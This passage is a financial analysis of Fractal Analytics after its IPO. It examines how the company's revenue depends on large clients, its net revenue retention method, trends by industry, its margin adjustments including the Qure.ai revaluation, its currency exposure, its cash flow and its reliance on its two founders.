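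## Large clients: who pays, how much and for how long

The service contracts that Fractal hopes to win through its research come mostly from very large companies, which it calls Must Win Clients. As HDFC Securities explained in a note on the offering, the term covers only companies that have brought in revenue over the previous 12 months, so despite the name, Fractal has already won them. Each must also pass at least one of these tests:

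- over $10 billion in annual revenue
- over $20 billion in stock-market value
- over 30 million end-customers

On Fractal's May 2026 call, Velamakanni said that a company with revenue of only $100 million could qualify under the last test if it served 30 million customers.

Fractal aims to earn between $2 million and $100 million a year from each client. Velamakanni said that an account becomes profitable once it reliably brings in $2 million to $3 million a year, which is harder to reach with a smaller company. This is probably because Fractal has to learn every new client's data and systems, whatever the client's size, and can spread that cost across more projects at a large client. He did not rule out selling self-service versions of Cogentiq to smaller companies later.

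Growth therefore depends on selling more to the same companies. A client that once wanted a model of how its sales respond to prices may now ask Fractal to redesign its whole process for setting prices and promotions. Fractal used to deal mainly with heads of data and technology, but Velamakanni said that finance, marketing and personnel chiefs now commission work too.

The table shows how many clients paid Fractal.ai more than a given amount over the previous 12 months. A client that paid over $20 million counts toward all three rows. The first three columns come from Fractal Analytics' *Basis for Offer Price* (2026), the part of the February prospectus meant to justify the share price. The last column comes from Fractal's July call.

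| Annual revenue from the client | March 2023 | March 2024 | March 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over $1 million | 45 | 48 | 53 | 58 |
| Over $5 million | 10 | 11 | 15 | 19 |
| Over $20 million | 1 | 2 | 5 | 5 |

The strategy has worked with some clients, but most Must Win Clients still pay Fractal little. Fractal had 113 of them in March 2025, when only 53 clients of any kind paid more than $1 million. At least 60 Must Win Clients therefore paid $1 million or less, at most half of Fractal's minimum target. The average was about $2.3 million, but a few very large accounts raised it.

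### Which companies are clients

In its pricing document, Fractal Analytics named eight clients: Citibank, Costco, Franklin Templeton, Mars, Mondelez, Nationwide, Nestle and Philips. The list does not include Nvidia, Microsoft, Apple or Tesla, which *AI Firm Fractal Analytics’ ₹49 Billion IPO* (Paul, 2025) described as clients when Fractal filed its draft prospectus.

Fractal works for some companies of this kind. It counted eight of the world's 20 largest technology, media and telecoms companies as clients in March 2025. On its March 2026 call, Fractal said it had become a preferred supplier to two of the "magnificent seven" (the four companies on Paul's list plus Alphabet, Amazon and Meta), but it did not name them.

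Microsoft gave Fractal its 2025 partner award for retail and consumer goods, which recognises companies that build AI for clients on Microsoft's cloud. The award does not show that Microsoft itself buys anything from Fractal.

The press reports may still be right, because large companies often restrict how suppliers use their names, and Fractal presented its eight names as examples. But investors cannot tell from the list how much Fractal depends on any one technology company.

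### Net revenue retention

Net revenue retention measures whether existing clients are spending more or less. Fractal takes the clients it had at the start of a period and divides its revenue from them in that period by its revenue from them in the previous one. A result of 110% means those clients spent 10% more.

The Fractal.ai segment had net revenue retention of 121.3% in FY25. Applied to its FY24 revenue of ₹21,615 million, that rate gives about ₹26,219 million from existing clients. The segment's FY25 revenue was ₹27,037 million, so about ₹818 million, or 3% of the total, seems to have come from new clients.

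The same calculation gives an impossible result for FY24. Retention that year was 110.2%, and 110.2% of FY23's ₹19,691 million is ₹21,699 million. This is ₹84 million more than the segment's total FY24 revenue, which would mean that revenue from new clients was negative.

Fractal's retention figure almost certainly excludes clients that left. The company's published definition covers extra sales and "contractions" but does not mention clients that stop buying altogether. On the March 2026 call, Bhat split revenue growth into existing clients, new clients and "churn", meaning lost clients. If the retention figure already included lost clients, subtracting churn separately would count them twice.

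This makes retention look higher than under the stricter definition many software companies use. Suppose three clients each pay ₹100 million. The next year one pays ₹130 million, one still pays ₹100 million and the third leaves. The stricter method divides ₹230 million by the original ₹300 million, which gives 77%. Fractal's method appears to leave out the third client and divide ₹230 million by ₹200 million, which gives 115%.

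Fractal.ai grew by 9.8% in FY24, although existing clients alone contributed 10.2 percentage points of growth. Lost clients must therefore have reduced growth by 0.4 points more than new clients added. The 3% figure for new clients in FY25 is also too low, because it leaves out new revenue that only replaced what lost clients had paid. If Fractal lost 1% of its revenue from clients leaving, which Velamakanni described as normal, new clients brought in about ₹1,080 million, or 4% of the total.

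The two methods give similar results as long as Fractal loses few clients. Exchange rates distort the figure much more. The table shows the parts of growth that Fractal reported in March and July, in percentage points, next to its total growth.

| Period | Existing clients | New clients | Lost clients | Growth in rupees | Constant-currency growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April to December 2025 | +15 | +6 | −1 | 20% | 15% |
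| October to December 2025 | +14 | +8 | −0.5 | 21% | 14% |
| April to June 2026 | +17 | +3 | 0 | 20% | 9% |

The three parts add up to the growth in rupees, so the contribution from existing clients includes the gain from a weaker rupee. In April to June 2026 Fractal reported retention of 117%, up from 108% a year earlier. But excluding exchange-rate changes, revenue grew by only 9%. New clients provided about three points of that, so existing clients were spending about 6% more. The same calculation gives a similar figure for October to December 2025, so the rise in retention from 114% to 117% between those quarters probably came from the exchange rate.

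### Why the Must Win share fell

Must Win Clients brought in 89.8% of Fractal.ai's revenue in FY24, 80.8% in FY25 and 79.6% in the half-year to September 2025. Their number rose from 110 to 122 over the same period. Their share of revenue could fall while their number rose because a company with one small trial project counts as much as one that pays $20 million a year.

Fractal's revenue from its Must Win Clients grew by 12% in FY25, while revenue from all other clients rose from ₹2,194 million to ₹5,200 million. New clients can account for at most about a third of that second increase, even if none of them met the Must Win tests. The rest, at least ₹1,900 million, must have come from existing clients.

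One possible explanation is that some large clients stopped meeting the tests, for example because their market value fell below $20 billion. All their revenue would then have moved to the other group, even if they spent the same amount.

Another possible explanation is that one or two clients outside the Must Win definition suddenly spent much more. Fractal's revenue from technology, media and telecoms companies rose by 38%, or ₹2,220 million, in FY25. One of its American technology clients later cut its spending during a restructuring, and Velamakanni said in March 2026 that this client was a smaller company than a typical Fractal client. As its spending fell, the Must Win share recovered, reaching 83% in October to December 2025 and 85% in April to June 2026. The timing fits this explanation, but Fractal has not disclosed how much the client paid.

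In either case, the lower share does not show that Fractal turned towards small companies. The recovery is also not very impressive if it came partly from losing business elsewhere.

The number of Must Win Clients is hard to interpret. Bhat put it at 127 in December 2025, but Fractal's annual report gave 104 for March 2026. Some of the drop may reflect lost clients, since Fractal worked with 36 of the 100 largest companies in its main industries (20 in each of five) in March 2025 but only 31 a year later, according to the annual report. Any clients that left must have been small, because the number paying more than $1 million rose from 58 to 59 between December and March. Fractal may also have changed how it counts, for example by treating several subsidiaries as one client.

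### Growth by industry

Fractal divides its clients into four main industries, which have grown at very different rates. The table gives each industry's share of Fractal.ai revenue in FY26 and its growth from a year earlier, in rupees. The figures for Q4 FY26 come from Fractal Analytics' *Fractal Reports Profit Growth of 109% for Q4* (2026), and those for Q2 FY27 from Business Standard.

| Industry | Share of FY26 revenue | FY26 | Q4 FY26 | Q1 FY27 | Q2 FY27 |
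|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer goods and retail | 37.0% | 12% | 11% | 19% | 11% |
| Technology, media and telecoms | 25.0% | −1% | −19% | −22% | n/a |
| Healthcare and life sciences | 19.3% | 66% | 82% | 69% | 79% |
| Banking, financial services and insurance | 12.2% | 32% | 42% | 36% | 30% |

Healthcare and life sciences made up only 14% of Fractal.ai's revenue in FY25 but provided almost half of its growth in FY26. Bhat attributed this growth to earlier investment in the skills such clients need. For one large pharmaceutical company, Fractal built a system that answers doctors' questions and cites its evidence. Velamakanni said an answer used to take about four days and now takes 15 to 60 seconds.

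In July 2026 Velamakanni announced one of the largest programmes in Fractal's history, to modernise a healthcare company's data and prepare it for AI. This is probably the contract with a large American healthcare organisation that Fractal Analytics announced in August in *Fractal Wins US$17M+ Multi-Year AI Deal* (2026). Even if it lasted only two years, it would bring in about $8.5 million a year, or roughly 2% of Fractal's revenue at its current rate. A client that pays more than $20 million a year therefore probably has several contracts, and can cut some of them without leaving.

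Consumer goods and retail is still the largest group, but it is growing slowly. Velamakanni said many consumer-goods companies froze their spending when the United States announced new tariffs in April 2025. Fractal's revenue growth from this group in Q2 FY27 was weaker than the 11% in the table suggests. Exchange rates roughly doubled the whole company's growth, and if they added as many percentage points to this group's growth, its underlying growth was only about 2%.

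#### The fall in technology and telecoms

At first, Fractal's management blamed the decline in technology, media and telecoms on individual clients. By May 2026 it had identified three:

- A telecoms company in Australia set up a joint venture with another supplier and moved its work there. Fractal's revenue from the client fell almost to zero.
- The American company that was restructuring, which sells software to businesses, reduced its spending.
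- One of the magnificent seven was the client whose work the data delay held up.

Velamakanni estimated that without these three clients, Fractal's revenue would have grown by around 27% in FY26 instead of 19%. He expected the group to do better over the next few quarters, but revenue from them fell by 22% in the next quarter. With the same rough adjustment for exchange rates, the fall was closer to 30%. Annual revenue from one of the three also dropped below $20 million.

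On the July call, Velamakanni said Fractal would no longer discuss individual clients unless something dramatic had happened. He suggested a wider cause: the largest technology companies had almost doubled their capital spending on AI and were cutting running costs to compensate. The work they buy from Fractal would normally be a running cost. But he took most of the blame for Fractal's own execution.

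A joint venture or a late data delivery affects one client once, so the decline should end after a year. But if technology companies are permanently moving money from outside help to data centres, Fractal could lose more work, even from clients that have no problems of their own.

Velamakanni also said in July that the decline was "bottoming out", because Fractal had won new work from existing clients in the group. This time he was right for at least one quarter, as revenue from technology, media and telecoms rose by 6% between Q1 and Q2 FY27. But if revenue was about the same in the first two quarters of FY26, Q2 FY27 revenue was still around 17% lower than a year earlier.

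### Dependence on a few clients and one country

Fractal's ten largest clients provided 54.2% of its revenue in the half-year to September 2025. The next ten provided 18%, and all the others about 28%. The largest client accounted for 8.2%, according to Equentis' *Fractal Analytics Ltd IPO*, down from the 9.8% that Outlook Business reported for FY25.

Losing a client with an 8.2% share could greatly reduce Fractal's profit, which is small compared with its revenue. The largest client paid about ₹1,245 million in that half-year, while the whole company earned ₹1,036 million before tax and exceptional items. If the client left and Fractal could immediately cut all the direct costs of serving it, profit would fall by about ₹570 million, or more than half, assuming the client's work earned an average gross margin. If Fractal had to keep paying the staff without finding them other work, most or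 all of the profit could disappear.

Clients rarely leave completely. Churn is about 1% of revenue a year, which makes an average relationship of more than eight years plausible. Long relationships also give Fractal an advantage over rivals, because its staff already know the clients' data and the people who use it.

But a long relationship does not guarantee steady revenue. The Australian telecoms company's chief executive agreed to the joint venture, so the managers who worked with Fractal may have had little say. Satisfied clients can also cut their spending. Fractal's net promoter score was a healthy 77 in the same quarter that its revenue from technology and telecoms clients fell by 22%. The score is the percentage of clients who rate Fractal 9 or 10 out of 10 minus the percentage who give it 6 or less.

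The ten largest clients' share of revenue fell to 51.8% in April to June 2026, from 55.9% a year earlier. Velamakanni presented this as a reduction in risk, which is partly right because more clients now pay over $5 million a year. But the share also falls when a large client spends less, as at least one technology or telecoms client did.

Having many clients gives less protection when most of them are in the same country. The United States provided 64.9% of Fractal's revenue in the half-year to September 2025, down slightly from 66.0% in FY23. Europe's share rose from 16.8% to 21.0% over the same period, with most of the offsetting decline in Asia and other regions. The American tariffs showed that one government decision can make many clients delay spending at once. More than 70% of Fractal's revenue is in dollars, so most of its contracts carry the same currency risk.

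## Why the profit margins swing

Fractal made a profit in FY23, a loss in FY24 and a profit again in FY25, although its running costs fell as a share of revenue each year. The FY23 profit came from revaluing its stake in Qure.ai. Excluding that gain, Fractal's results improved steadily over the three years.

A profit margin is profit as a percentage of revenue. Fractal publishes four versions, which deduct different costs:

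- Gross margin deducts only the direct cost of delivering the work.
- Net margin deducts every cost, including tax.
- EBITDA margin leaves out interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. Depreciation and amortisation spread the cost of long-lasting purchases, such as laptops and software, over the years in which Fractal uses them.
- Adjusted EBITDA margin also leaves out stock options, some bonuses, investment income, exceptional items and Fractal's share of Qure.ai's losses.

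Fractal calculates EBITDA by adding interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation back to its net profit. A one-off gain therefore raises EBITDA as much as it raises pre-tax profit. The figures in the table come from the pricing document Fractal issued in February 2026.

| Margin | FY23 | FY24 | FY25 | April to September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net | 9.8% | −2.5% | 8.0% | 4.5% |
| EBITDA | 22.0% | 4.4% | 14.4% | 11.9% |
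| Adjusted EBITDA | 6.8% | 10.6% | 17.4% | 15.0% |

In FY24 the net margin fell by 12 percentage points while the adjusted EBITDA margin rose by almost four. Gross margin has been fairly steady in recent quarters. It was 47.2% in October to December 2025 (Fractal Analytics, *Newly Listed Fractal Crosses INR 1,001 m Net Income in Q3*, 2026) and 46% in April to June 2026 (Fractal Analytics, *Fractal posts 20% revenue growth and 92% net income growth*, 2026).

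### How Qure.ai turned a loss into a profit

In FY23, Fractal lost ₹2,105 million, or 10.6% of revenue, before tax and exceptional items. An exceptional gain of ₹5,239 million turned this loss into a pre-tax profit of ₹3,134 million, according to the accounts in the draft prospectus, which India Infoline republished. After ₹1,190 million in tax, the profit was ₹1,944 million.

Until April 2022 Qure.ai was a subsidiary, so Fractal Analytics included all of Qure.ai's revenue, costs, assets and liabilities in the group accounts. According to Fractal's 2023–24 annual report, it lost control of Qure.ai because Qure.ai sought money from outside investors. Fractal then removed Qure.ai's assets and liabilities from its accounts and recorded the shares it had kept at fair value, an estimate of what they would sell for. This produced a gain of ₹5,410 million, which a separate write-down reduced to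 ₹5,239 million.

The gain was non-cash and did not come from clients. It explains the 22.0% EBITDA margin, which would have been −4.4% without exceptional items.

Since then, Qure.ai has reduced Fractal's profit. Fractal's share of its losses was ₹290 million in FY23, ₹163 million in FY24 and ₹297 million in FY25. Between April and September 2025 it was ₹438 million, about double the ₹215 million of a year earlier, according to B S R & Co. LLP's *Independent Auditor’s Examination Report on Restated Consolidated Financial Information* (2026). The ₹438 million was 2.8% of Fractal's revenue for that half-year, when its net margin was 4.5%.

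These losses reduce the value of the Qure.ai stake in Fractal's accounts. They do not reduce Fractal's cash unless it puts more money into Qure.ai. By September 2025, they had offset almost ₹1,200 million of the gain Fractal recorded in FY23.

### Two items that raised profit in FY25

Fractal's 8.0% net margin in FY25 also overstates its underlying profitability, because its tax bill was only ₹174 million on a pre-tax profit of ₹2,380 million, a rate of 7%. India had cut its tax on long-term capital gains from 20% to 12.5%, which let Fractal cancel ₹370 million of tax it had expected to pay in the future.

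Most of that expected tax was probably on the Qure.ai gain. Fractal had set aside ₹1,011 million for future taxes in FY23, the year of the gain. Cutting the tax rate from 20% to 12.5% reduces the tax by 37.5%, and ₹370 million is about 37% of ₹1,011 million. If most of the expected tax was on that gain, the revaluation raised Fractal's profit in two different years.

Fractal also recorded a ₹270 million exceptional gain in FY25, which it linked to another revaluation of its Qure.ai stake. Excluding this gain, the ₹42 million of tax on it, and the ₹370 million tax benefit, profit would have been about ₹1,610 million and the net margin would have been 5.8%. That is still far better than in FY24, when Fractal lost money even before a small exceptional loss.

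The tax change also distorts the half-year figures. Fractal's profit before tax rose from a little over ₹500 million in April to September 2024 to ₹988 million a year later, but its net margin fell from 5.6% to 4.5%. A tax credit had lifted net profit to ₹729 million in the earlier period, while a year later Fractal paid tax at a more normal rate and kept ₹709 million.

### From EBITDA to adjusted EBITDA

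Fractal gives investors the adjusted figure as a measure of its "normalized operating results". The table shows how Fractal calculates it from EBITDA, in millions of rupees. In FY25, EBITDA was the profit of ₹2,206 million plus ₹174 million of tax, ₹577 million of finance costs and ₹1,023 million of depreciation and amortisation.

| Item | FY23 | FY24 | FY25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBITDA | 4,368 | 972 | 3,980 |
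| Stock options | +1,587 | +963 | +798 |
| Cash bonuses linked to stock options | +379 | +241 | +231 |
| Retention bonuses after acquisitions | +541 | +383 | +293 |
| Other income | −583 | −456 | −508 |
| Exceptional items | −5,239 | +55 | −270 |
| Share of Qure.ai's losses | +290 | +163 | +297 |
| Adjusted EBITDA | 1,343 | 2,321 | 4,821 |

Some of these adjustments make the results easier to compare. Removing exceptional items takes out the Qure.ai revaluations, which would otherwise dominate the results. Removing other income is also reasonable, because it consists mainly of interest, investment gains and currency gains. Both adjustments lowered the FY25 figure, so Fractal is not removing only the items that hurt its results.

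Qure.ai's losses are a recurring item for Fractal, which has recorded a share of them in every period since it lost control of the company. A measure of Fractal's own operations can reasonably exclude them, because Fractal does not run Qure.ai. But Fractal's shareholders still bear those losses through its stake.

Retention bonuses, which Fractal pays to persuade employees of companies it acquires to stay, fell from ₹541 million in FY23 to ₹293 million in FY25 as its 2020 to 2022 acquisitions grew older. Each bonus eventually ends, but Fractal has set aside part of the money from its share offering for more acquisitions, which could bring new bonuses.

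#### Stock options are part of pay

The cost of stock options is the hardest exclusion from adjusted EBITDA to justify. Fractal has granted options since FY08, and they help it attract and keep staff. If it stopped, it would probably have to pay higher salaries, which would reduce adjusted EBITDA.

Stock options dilute shareholders' ownership, even though Fractal pays no cash when it grants them. In FY25 it earned ₹14.49 per existing share, but ₹13.36, or 8% less, after allowing for additional shares it might have to issue, mainly to employees. The bonuses linked to options are a direct cash expense.

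Fractal has a reason for showing results without the option expense, which can change sharply even when the options have not changed. Suppose Fractal grants options worth ₹100 million, and employees can exercise a quarter of them after each of the next four years. Fractal accounts for each portion as a separate grant and spreads its cost over the time employees must wait to exercise it. The expense is about ₹52 million in the first year, ₹27 million in the second, ₹15 million in the third and ₹6 million in the fourth.

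Fractal made most of its grants towards the end of FY22, so much of the expense fell in FY23, and it has declined since. Another large round of grants would raise it again. Averaging the expense over several years therefore gives a better estimate of normal staff costs than leaving it out.

The next table compares the adjusted EBITDA margin with the margin after deducting options and both kinds of bonus. The second row is revenue minus all staff costs and other running expenses.

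| Margin | FY23 | FY24 | FY25 | April to September 2024 | April to September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted EBITDA | 6.8% | 10.6% | 17.4% | 15.9% | 15.0% |
| After options and bonuses | −5.9% | 3.3% | 12.7% | 10.3% | 12.8% |

Fractal is right that its underlying results improved between FY23 and FY25. Its adjusted margin rose by 10.6 percentage points, which understates the improvement, since the margin after options and bonuses rose by 18.5 points. But the adjusted margin also makes Fractal's FY25 profitability look almost five points higher than it was.

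In April to September 2025, the adjusted margin fell by about one percentage point from a year earlier, while the margin after options and bonuses rose by two and a half. Options and bonuses fell from ₹727 million to ₹336 million, but the adjusted margin excludes these costs, so the saving did not raise it. If some employees received higher salaries in place of options, the adjusted margin would fall even if their total pay stayed the same.

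#### Costs that neither EBITDA figure includes

Most of Fractal's office rent does not reduce EBITDA, because accounting rules treat a long lease as if the company had borrowed money to buy the right to use the building. The cost appears instead as depreciation and interest. These lease charges came to ₹461 million in FY25, or 1.7% of revenue, up from ₹290 million in FY24.

Fractal also recorded ₹511 million of amortisation in FY25, up from ₹321 million, on software and other intangible assets, some of which it had developed itself. If engineers spend a year building a product and Fractal records their work as an asset, the cost reduces profit gradually through amortisation and never reduces EBITDA. These are ordinary costs of staying in business for a company that needs offices, computers and new software.

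### What improved between FY23 and FY25

The adjusted margin rose for different reasons in the two years. In FY24, almost all of the 3.8-point increase came from lower "other expenses", which cover most running costs apart from staff. Fractal cut recruitment spending from ₹169 million to ₹33 million by using fewer outside agencies. It also spent less on lawyers and other advisers because it bought fewer companies.

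The FY24 improvement came partly from the absence of two unusual costs. In FY23 Fractal set money aside to settle a tax offence, without admitting guilt, after it was late handing over tax it had deducted from payments. It also lost ₹152 million on derivative contracts it uses to protect itself against exchange-rate changes. Both costs reduced adjusted EBITDA, although neither is a normal cost of serving clients.

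Fractal also treats gains and losses on derivatives differently. It records losses under other expenses, which count towards adjusted EBITDA, but records gains under other income, which does not. The FY23 loss reduced that year's adjusted margin by 0.8 points, whereas the FY24 gain had no effect. About a fifth of the improvement in adjusted margin in FY24 therefore came from the absence of the FY23 loss.

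The profit margin improved more in FY25, rising 6.8 points. About 5.6 points of that came from pay growing more slowly than revenue, and the rest came from other expenses. Travel, software and cloud-computing costs each rose by at least 25%, roughly in line with revenue, but marketing costs fell by 31%.

### Strong and weak halves of the year

Since FY25, profit margins have swung most between halves of the year. In the table, the profit for October 2025 to March 2026 is the sum of Fractal's ₹1,001 million for the third quarter and the ₹115.6 crore (₹1,156 million) that Nahar (2026) gave for the fourth in *AI stock down 16% in 2 days*. The last row is approximate because it relies on Fractal's rounded growth rates for April to June 2026.

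| Period | Revenue (₹ million) | Net profit (₹ million) | Net margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to September 2024 | 13,007 | 729 | 5.6% |
| October 2024 to March 2025 | 14,647 | 1,477 | 10.1% |
| April to September 2025 | 15,590 | 709 | 4.5% |
| October 2025 to March 2026 | 17,407 | 2,157 | 12.4% |
| April to September 2026 | about 18,700 | about 1,520 | about 8% |

Fractal's full-year profit grew by 30% in FY26 to about ₹2,870 million, and its net margin was 8.7%. But its adjusted EBITDA margin was probably a little over 17.5%, barely higher than in FY25.

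Fractal's margins are lower in the first half because the annual pay rise comes before most of the year's revenue growth. Hiring widened the gap in FY26, because Fractal added most of its new staff in the first half but had 12% more revenue in the second.

Small changes in cost have a large effect on Fractal's profit because its margins are thin. If a company has revenue of ₹100 and costs of ₹92, it makes ₹8. A 3% rise in costs cuts that profit by ₹2.76, or about a third.

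Fractal's adjusted EBITDA margin fell from 22% in January to March 2026 to 17% in April to June. Net profit fell by about 37%, to roughly ₹720 million, even though revenue rose slightly. Fractal's July announcement led with 92% growth in net income, correctly measured against the same quarter a year earlier. That is the fairer comparison for a seasonal business. Anyone who estimated annual profit by multiplying the January-to-March figure by four would have expected far too much.

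Profit for July to September 2026 was ₹792 million, or 8.3% of revenue, compared with 4.2% a year earlier. Fractal Analytics' announcement, *Fractal delivers its first ever $100 million revenue quarter* (2026), reported EBITDA growth of 71%. In July the headline figure was adjusted EBITDA, which grew by 35%. The two percentages may measure different things, so they don't establish that the growth rate doubled in three months.

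Unadjusted EBITDA, as Fractal defined it in the prospectus, includes interest on bank deposits. At an assumed 6%, the offering money Fractal had not spent by the end of June would earn about ₹100 million a quarter. Repaying its long-term debt might save another ₹60 million a quarter, since its borrowings cost ₹255 million in interest in FY25. Both benefit shareholders, but the interest income will shrink as Fractal spends the money.

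### How a weaker rupee helps

Fractal earns most of its revenue abroad, but rupees make up a larger share of its costs than of its revenue. The United States alone provided 68.4% of revenue in January to March 2026, according to Mint's *Fractal Analytics: an AI leader, or expensive IT bet?* (2026).

Suppose an American client pays $100,000 for a project. Fractal spends $40,000 on staff in the United States and ₹3 million on staff in India. At 85 rupees to the dollar, it receives ₹8.5 million, spends ₹6.4 million and keeps ₹2.1 million, or 25%. At 93 rupees, it receives ₹9.3 million for the same project, spends ₹6.72 million and keeps ₹2.58 million, or 28%.

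This effect has been large in FY27. Revenue for July to September 2026 rose 19.8% in rupees but only 10.3% in constant currency (Makhana Mornings, *Fractal’s growth story looks different through currency and cash*, 2026). At the previous year's exchange rates, revenue would have been about ₹8,810 million instead of ₹9,565 million. Currency changes added roughly ₹760 million to revenue, almost as much as Fractal's profit for the quarter.

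Most of the ₹760 million probably did not become profit, because a weaker rupee also makes Fractal's foreign staff more expensive in rupees. Fractal would keep about ₹380 million before tax if its costs in foreign currencies equal half of its foreign revenue, and about ₹190 million if they equal three-quarters.

Net profit rose by ₹460 million from a year earlier. At a 25% tax rate, the currency effect would account for 30% to 60% of that increase. Interest earned and saved added an estimated ₹160 million, so more than half of the increase may have come from sources other than better or more profitable work.

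Hedging could reduce the currency benefit, at least for a while. Fractal uses forward contracts and options to protect part of its future revenue. If it has agreed to sell dollars at 88 rupees and the market rate reaches 93, it still receives 88 for those dollars. For this hedged revenue, the higher rate helps only when the old contracts end and Fractal can replace them on better terms.

A stronger rupee would have the opposite effect, reducing revenue while salaries in India stayed the same. Fractal could try to raise its dollar prices, but clients would have little reason to accept an increase just because the rupee had risen.

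### Cash flow

Operating cash flow, the cash that a company's normal business brings in or uses up, was a better guide to Fractal's progress than net profit because the Qure.ai revaluation did not affect it. Fractal's operations used ₹306 million, or 1.5% of revenue, in FY23, even though the company reported a large profit. They generated ₹1,595 million (7.3% of revenue) in FY24, when it reported a loss, and ₹3,970 million (14.4%) in FY25.

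Cash flow exceeded profit in FY25 mainly because depreciation and amortisation, stock options and Qure.ai's losses together reduced profit by ₹2,118 million without using cash. The exceptional gain and the future taxes that Fractal cancelled increased profit without adding cash. Adjusting the profit for all of these gives about ₹3,670 million. Much of the remaining difference is interest on debt, which companies normally count as a financing payment.

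Fractal's cash arrives very unevenly. The company generated only ₹79 million in April to September 2024, so almost all the cash for FY25 came in the second half. In April to September 2025 it used ₹214 million. Annual bonuses are a likely cause, because a company records their cost throughout the year but usually pays them after the year ends. Growth also uses cash, since Fractal pays new employees every month while clients may take weeks to pay their bills.

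In July to September 2026, Fractal's operating cash flow was ₹79.3 crore (₹793 million), almost exactly equal to its net profit, which is encouraging for a quarter in the weaker half of the year. The cash left for acquisitions or shareholders is smaller, because operating cash flow does not deduct spending on laptops or on software that Fractal records as an asset, and it normally leaves out most office rent.

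## Dependence on the founders

Srikanth Velamakanni and Pranay Agrawal have been with Fractal since 2000, so investors have never seen how the company would do without them. In a review of the offering, the investment website Multibagg AI called Fractal's "deep reliance on its two co-founders" a significant key-person risk, meaning that the business could suffer if either of them left, fell ill or stopped doing the job well.

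Fractal's abridged prospectus lists its top five risks: cyber-attacks, the loss of clients, weak demand in its main industries, future losses and legal proceedings. Dependence on the founders is not among them, though the full prospectus has a longer list. Outlook Business reported a more general staffing risk from the August draft, which said that failing to attract, train and keep AI specialists could hold back growth and reduce profit.

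A founder's departure could hurt the company if clients trust him personally or if he decides where the company is going. A founder who controls the votes creates a different problem, since he can stay in charge when other shareholders would rather replace him.

### Agrawal and the American clients

Fractal's offer documents listed Agrawal as a non-executive director, a title that usually means someone with no part in daily management. That title describes only his position in the Indian parent. Fractal Analytics' *Fractal Appoints Leandro DalleMule as Chief Practice Officer, Financial Services & Insurance* (2026) identifies him as co-founder and chief executive of Fractal USA, the American subsidiary.

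Agrawal's job probably covers most of Fractal's business, because most of the company's revenue comes from the United States. His authority also seems to extend beyond one country. In March 2026 the head of the consumer goods and retail practice, which serves Fractal's largest group of clients, left by mutual agreement. Her letter, which Fractal Analytics (2026) attached to a stock-exchange filing, begins "Hi Pranay", so she may well have reported to him.

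The founders once did much of the selling themselves. According to Junior VC's *Can 25,000 Cr Fractal Take Enterprise AI from India Globally?* (2025), Fractal moved its commercial base to New York in 2005, and Velamakanni and Agrawal began pitching to large American companies in person. Fractal had only about 100 employees two years later.

Fractal now has over 6,000 employees, with separate teams for winning clients and for looking after them. Under a reorganisation that Fractal Analytics (2026) announced on 30 April, its units for the Americas, Europe and Asia-Pacific are each responsible for their own client relationships, delivery and profit. DalleMule joined from Deloitte to run the financial services practice and deepen relationships with banks and insurers.

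This should make most accounts fairly safe if a founder leaves. The risk is harder to judge for the ten largest clients, which provide about half of Fractal's revenue. Two founders could easily know the senior executives at all ten, and an executive with a serious complaint might still call Agrawal.

Technology and telecoms clients cut their spending while both founders were still in their jobs, despite personal ties to them. A large client would also find it difficult to follow a departing founder to a new company, because it would leave behind the staff who know its data.

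### Velamakanni and the strategy

Velamakanni is group chief executive and executive vice-chairman. He is the one who has set the targets for pricing and research spending on earnings calls. In its pricing document, Fractal Analytics told investors that the founders had been "instrumental in our AI vision and thought leadership".

The April reorganisation shows how much could depend on Velamakanni. Fractal is regrouping its expertise into three areas: redesigning clients' work with AI, building the data and technology to support it, and preparing clients' employees. It is also creating a single sales function and making Cogentiq the foundation of everything it offers. Fractal planned to phase in these changes over several quarters. If Velamakanni left partway through, his successor would have to finish someone else's plan or start a new one.

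The board approved the management appointments that came with the plan, so Velamakanni did not act alone. But outside directors mostly choose among proposals from executives, and they rarely know the business as well as the executives do.

Velamakanni also has commitments outside Fractal. In February 2026 he sat on the boards of Metro Brands, NIIT, IdeaForge Technology and the Broadcast Audience Research Council. In April he became chairperson of Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's trade association, according to Fractal Analytics' *Newsroom* (2026). The Nasscom post may bring Fractal useful contacts, but it must take up some of his time during the reorganisation.

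### Influence without control

The founders hold too few shares to outvote the other shareholders. The promoter group (the five promoters and people or entities connected to them) held 18.18% of Fractal's issued shares before the offering and 17.0% after the company issued new shares.

The table compares this with the stakes of the two private-equity investors, TPG and Apax. Their stakes are estimates based on their earlier holdings and the shares they sold. The last column shows who nominated each director, according to the abridged prospectus.

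| Shareholders | Before the offering | After the offering | Directors in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promoter group | 18.2% | 17.0% | Velamakanni and Agrawal |
| TPG | about 27% | about 22% | Vivek Mohan; Gavin Patterson, jointly with Apax |
| Apax | about 20% | about 13% | Rohan Haldea (chairman); Patterson, jointly with TPG |
| Everyone else | about 35% | about 48% | Sasha Mirchandani, nominated by OLMO Capital |

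The other three of the nine directors, Neelam Dhawan, Karen Ann Terrell and Janaki Akella, were independent. Akella also sits on the board of the American subsidiary with both founders, so at least one independent director sees that business directly.

After the offering the promoter group had a larger stake than Apax, but TPG and Apax together still had about twice as many votes as the promoters. The promoters can sometimes block a special resolution, which an Indian company needs for changes such as amending its articles of association. A special resolution requires 75% of the votes cast, and a 17% stake is more than a quarter of the votes if fewer than 68% of shares are voted.

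A founder with few votes can still have great influence, because shareholders can vote him out but cannot make him stay. At the offer price of ₹900, TPG's remaining shares were worth roughly ₹34,500 million. If a founder's sudden exit cut the share price by 10%, TPG would lose about ₹3,450 million. TPG therefore has good reason to keep Velamakanni and Agrawal content, even when it disagrees with them.

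The founders also have a lot of money at stake. The promoter group's shares were worth about ₹26,300 million at the same price, and Inc42's *Fractal Bags INR 49 Cr From Cofounder Srikanth Velamakanni* reported that Velamakanni had put ₹49 crore (₹490 million) into the company. A founder who leaves can keep his shares, so his stake gives him some reason to stay, but a much stronger reason to make sure that any departure is on good terms and at a convenient time.

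### The dispute of 2006–07

Fractal has lost founders before. A Junior VC names five founders, all classmates from the Indian Institute of Management in Ahmedabad, who each put in ₹200,000: Velamakanni, Agrawal, Nirmal Palaparthi, Pradeep Suryanarayan and Ramakrishna Reddy. The article dates the start of the business to 2001, a year after its incorporation, so the details that follow may not all be exact.

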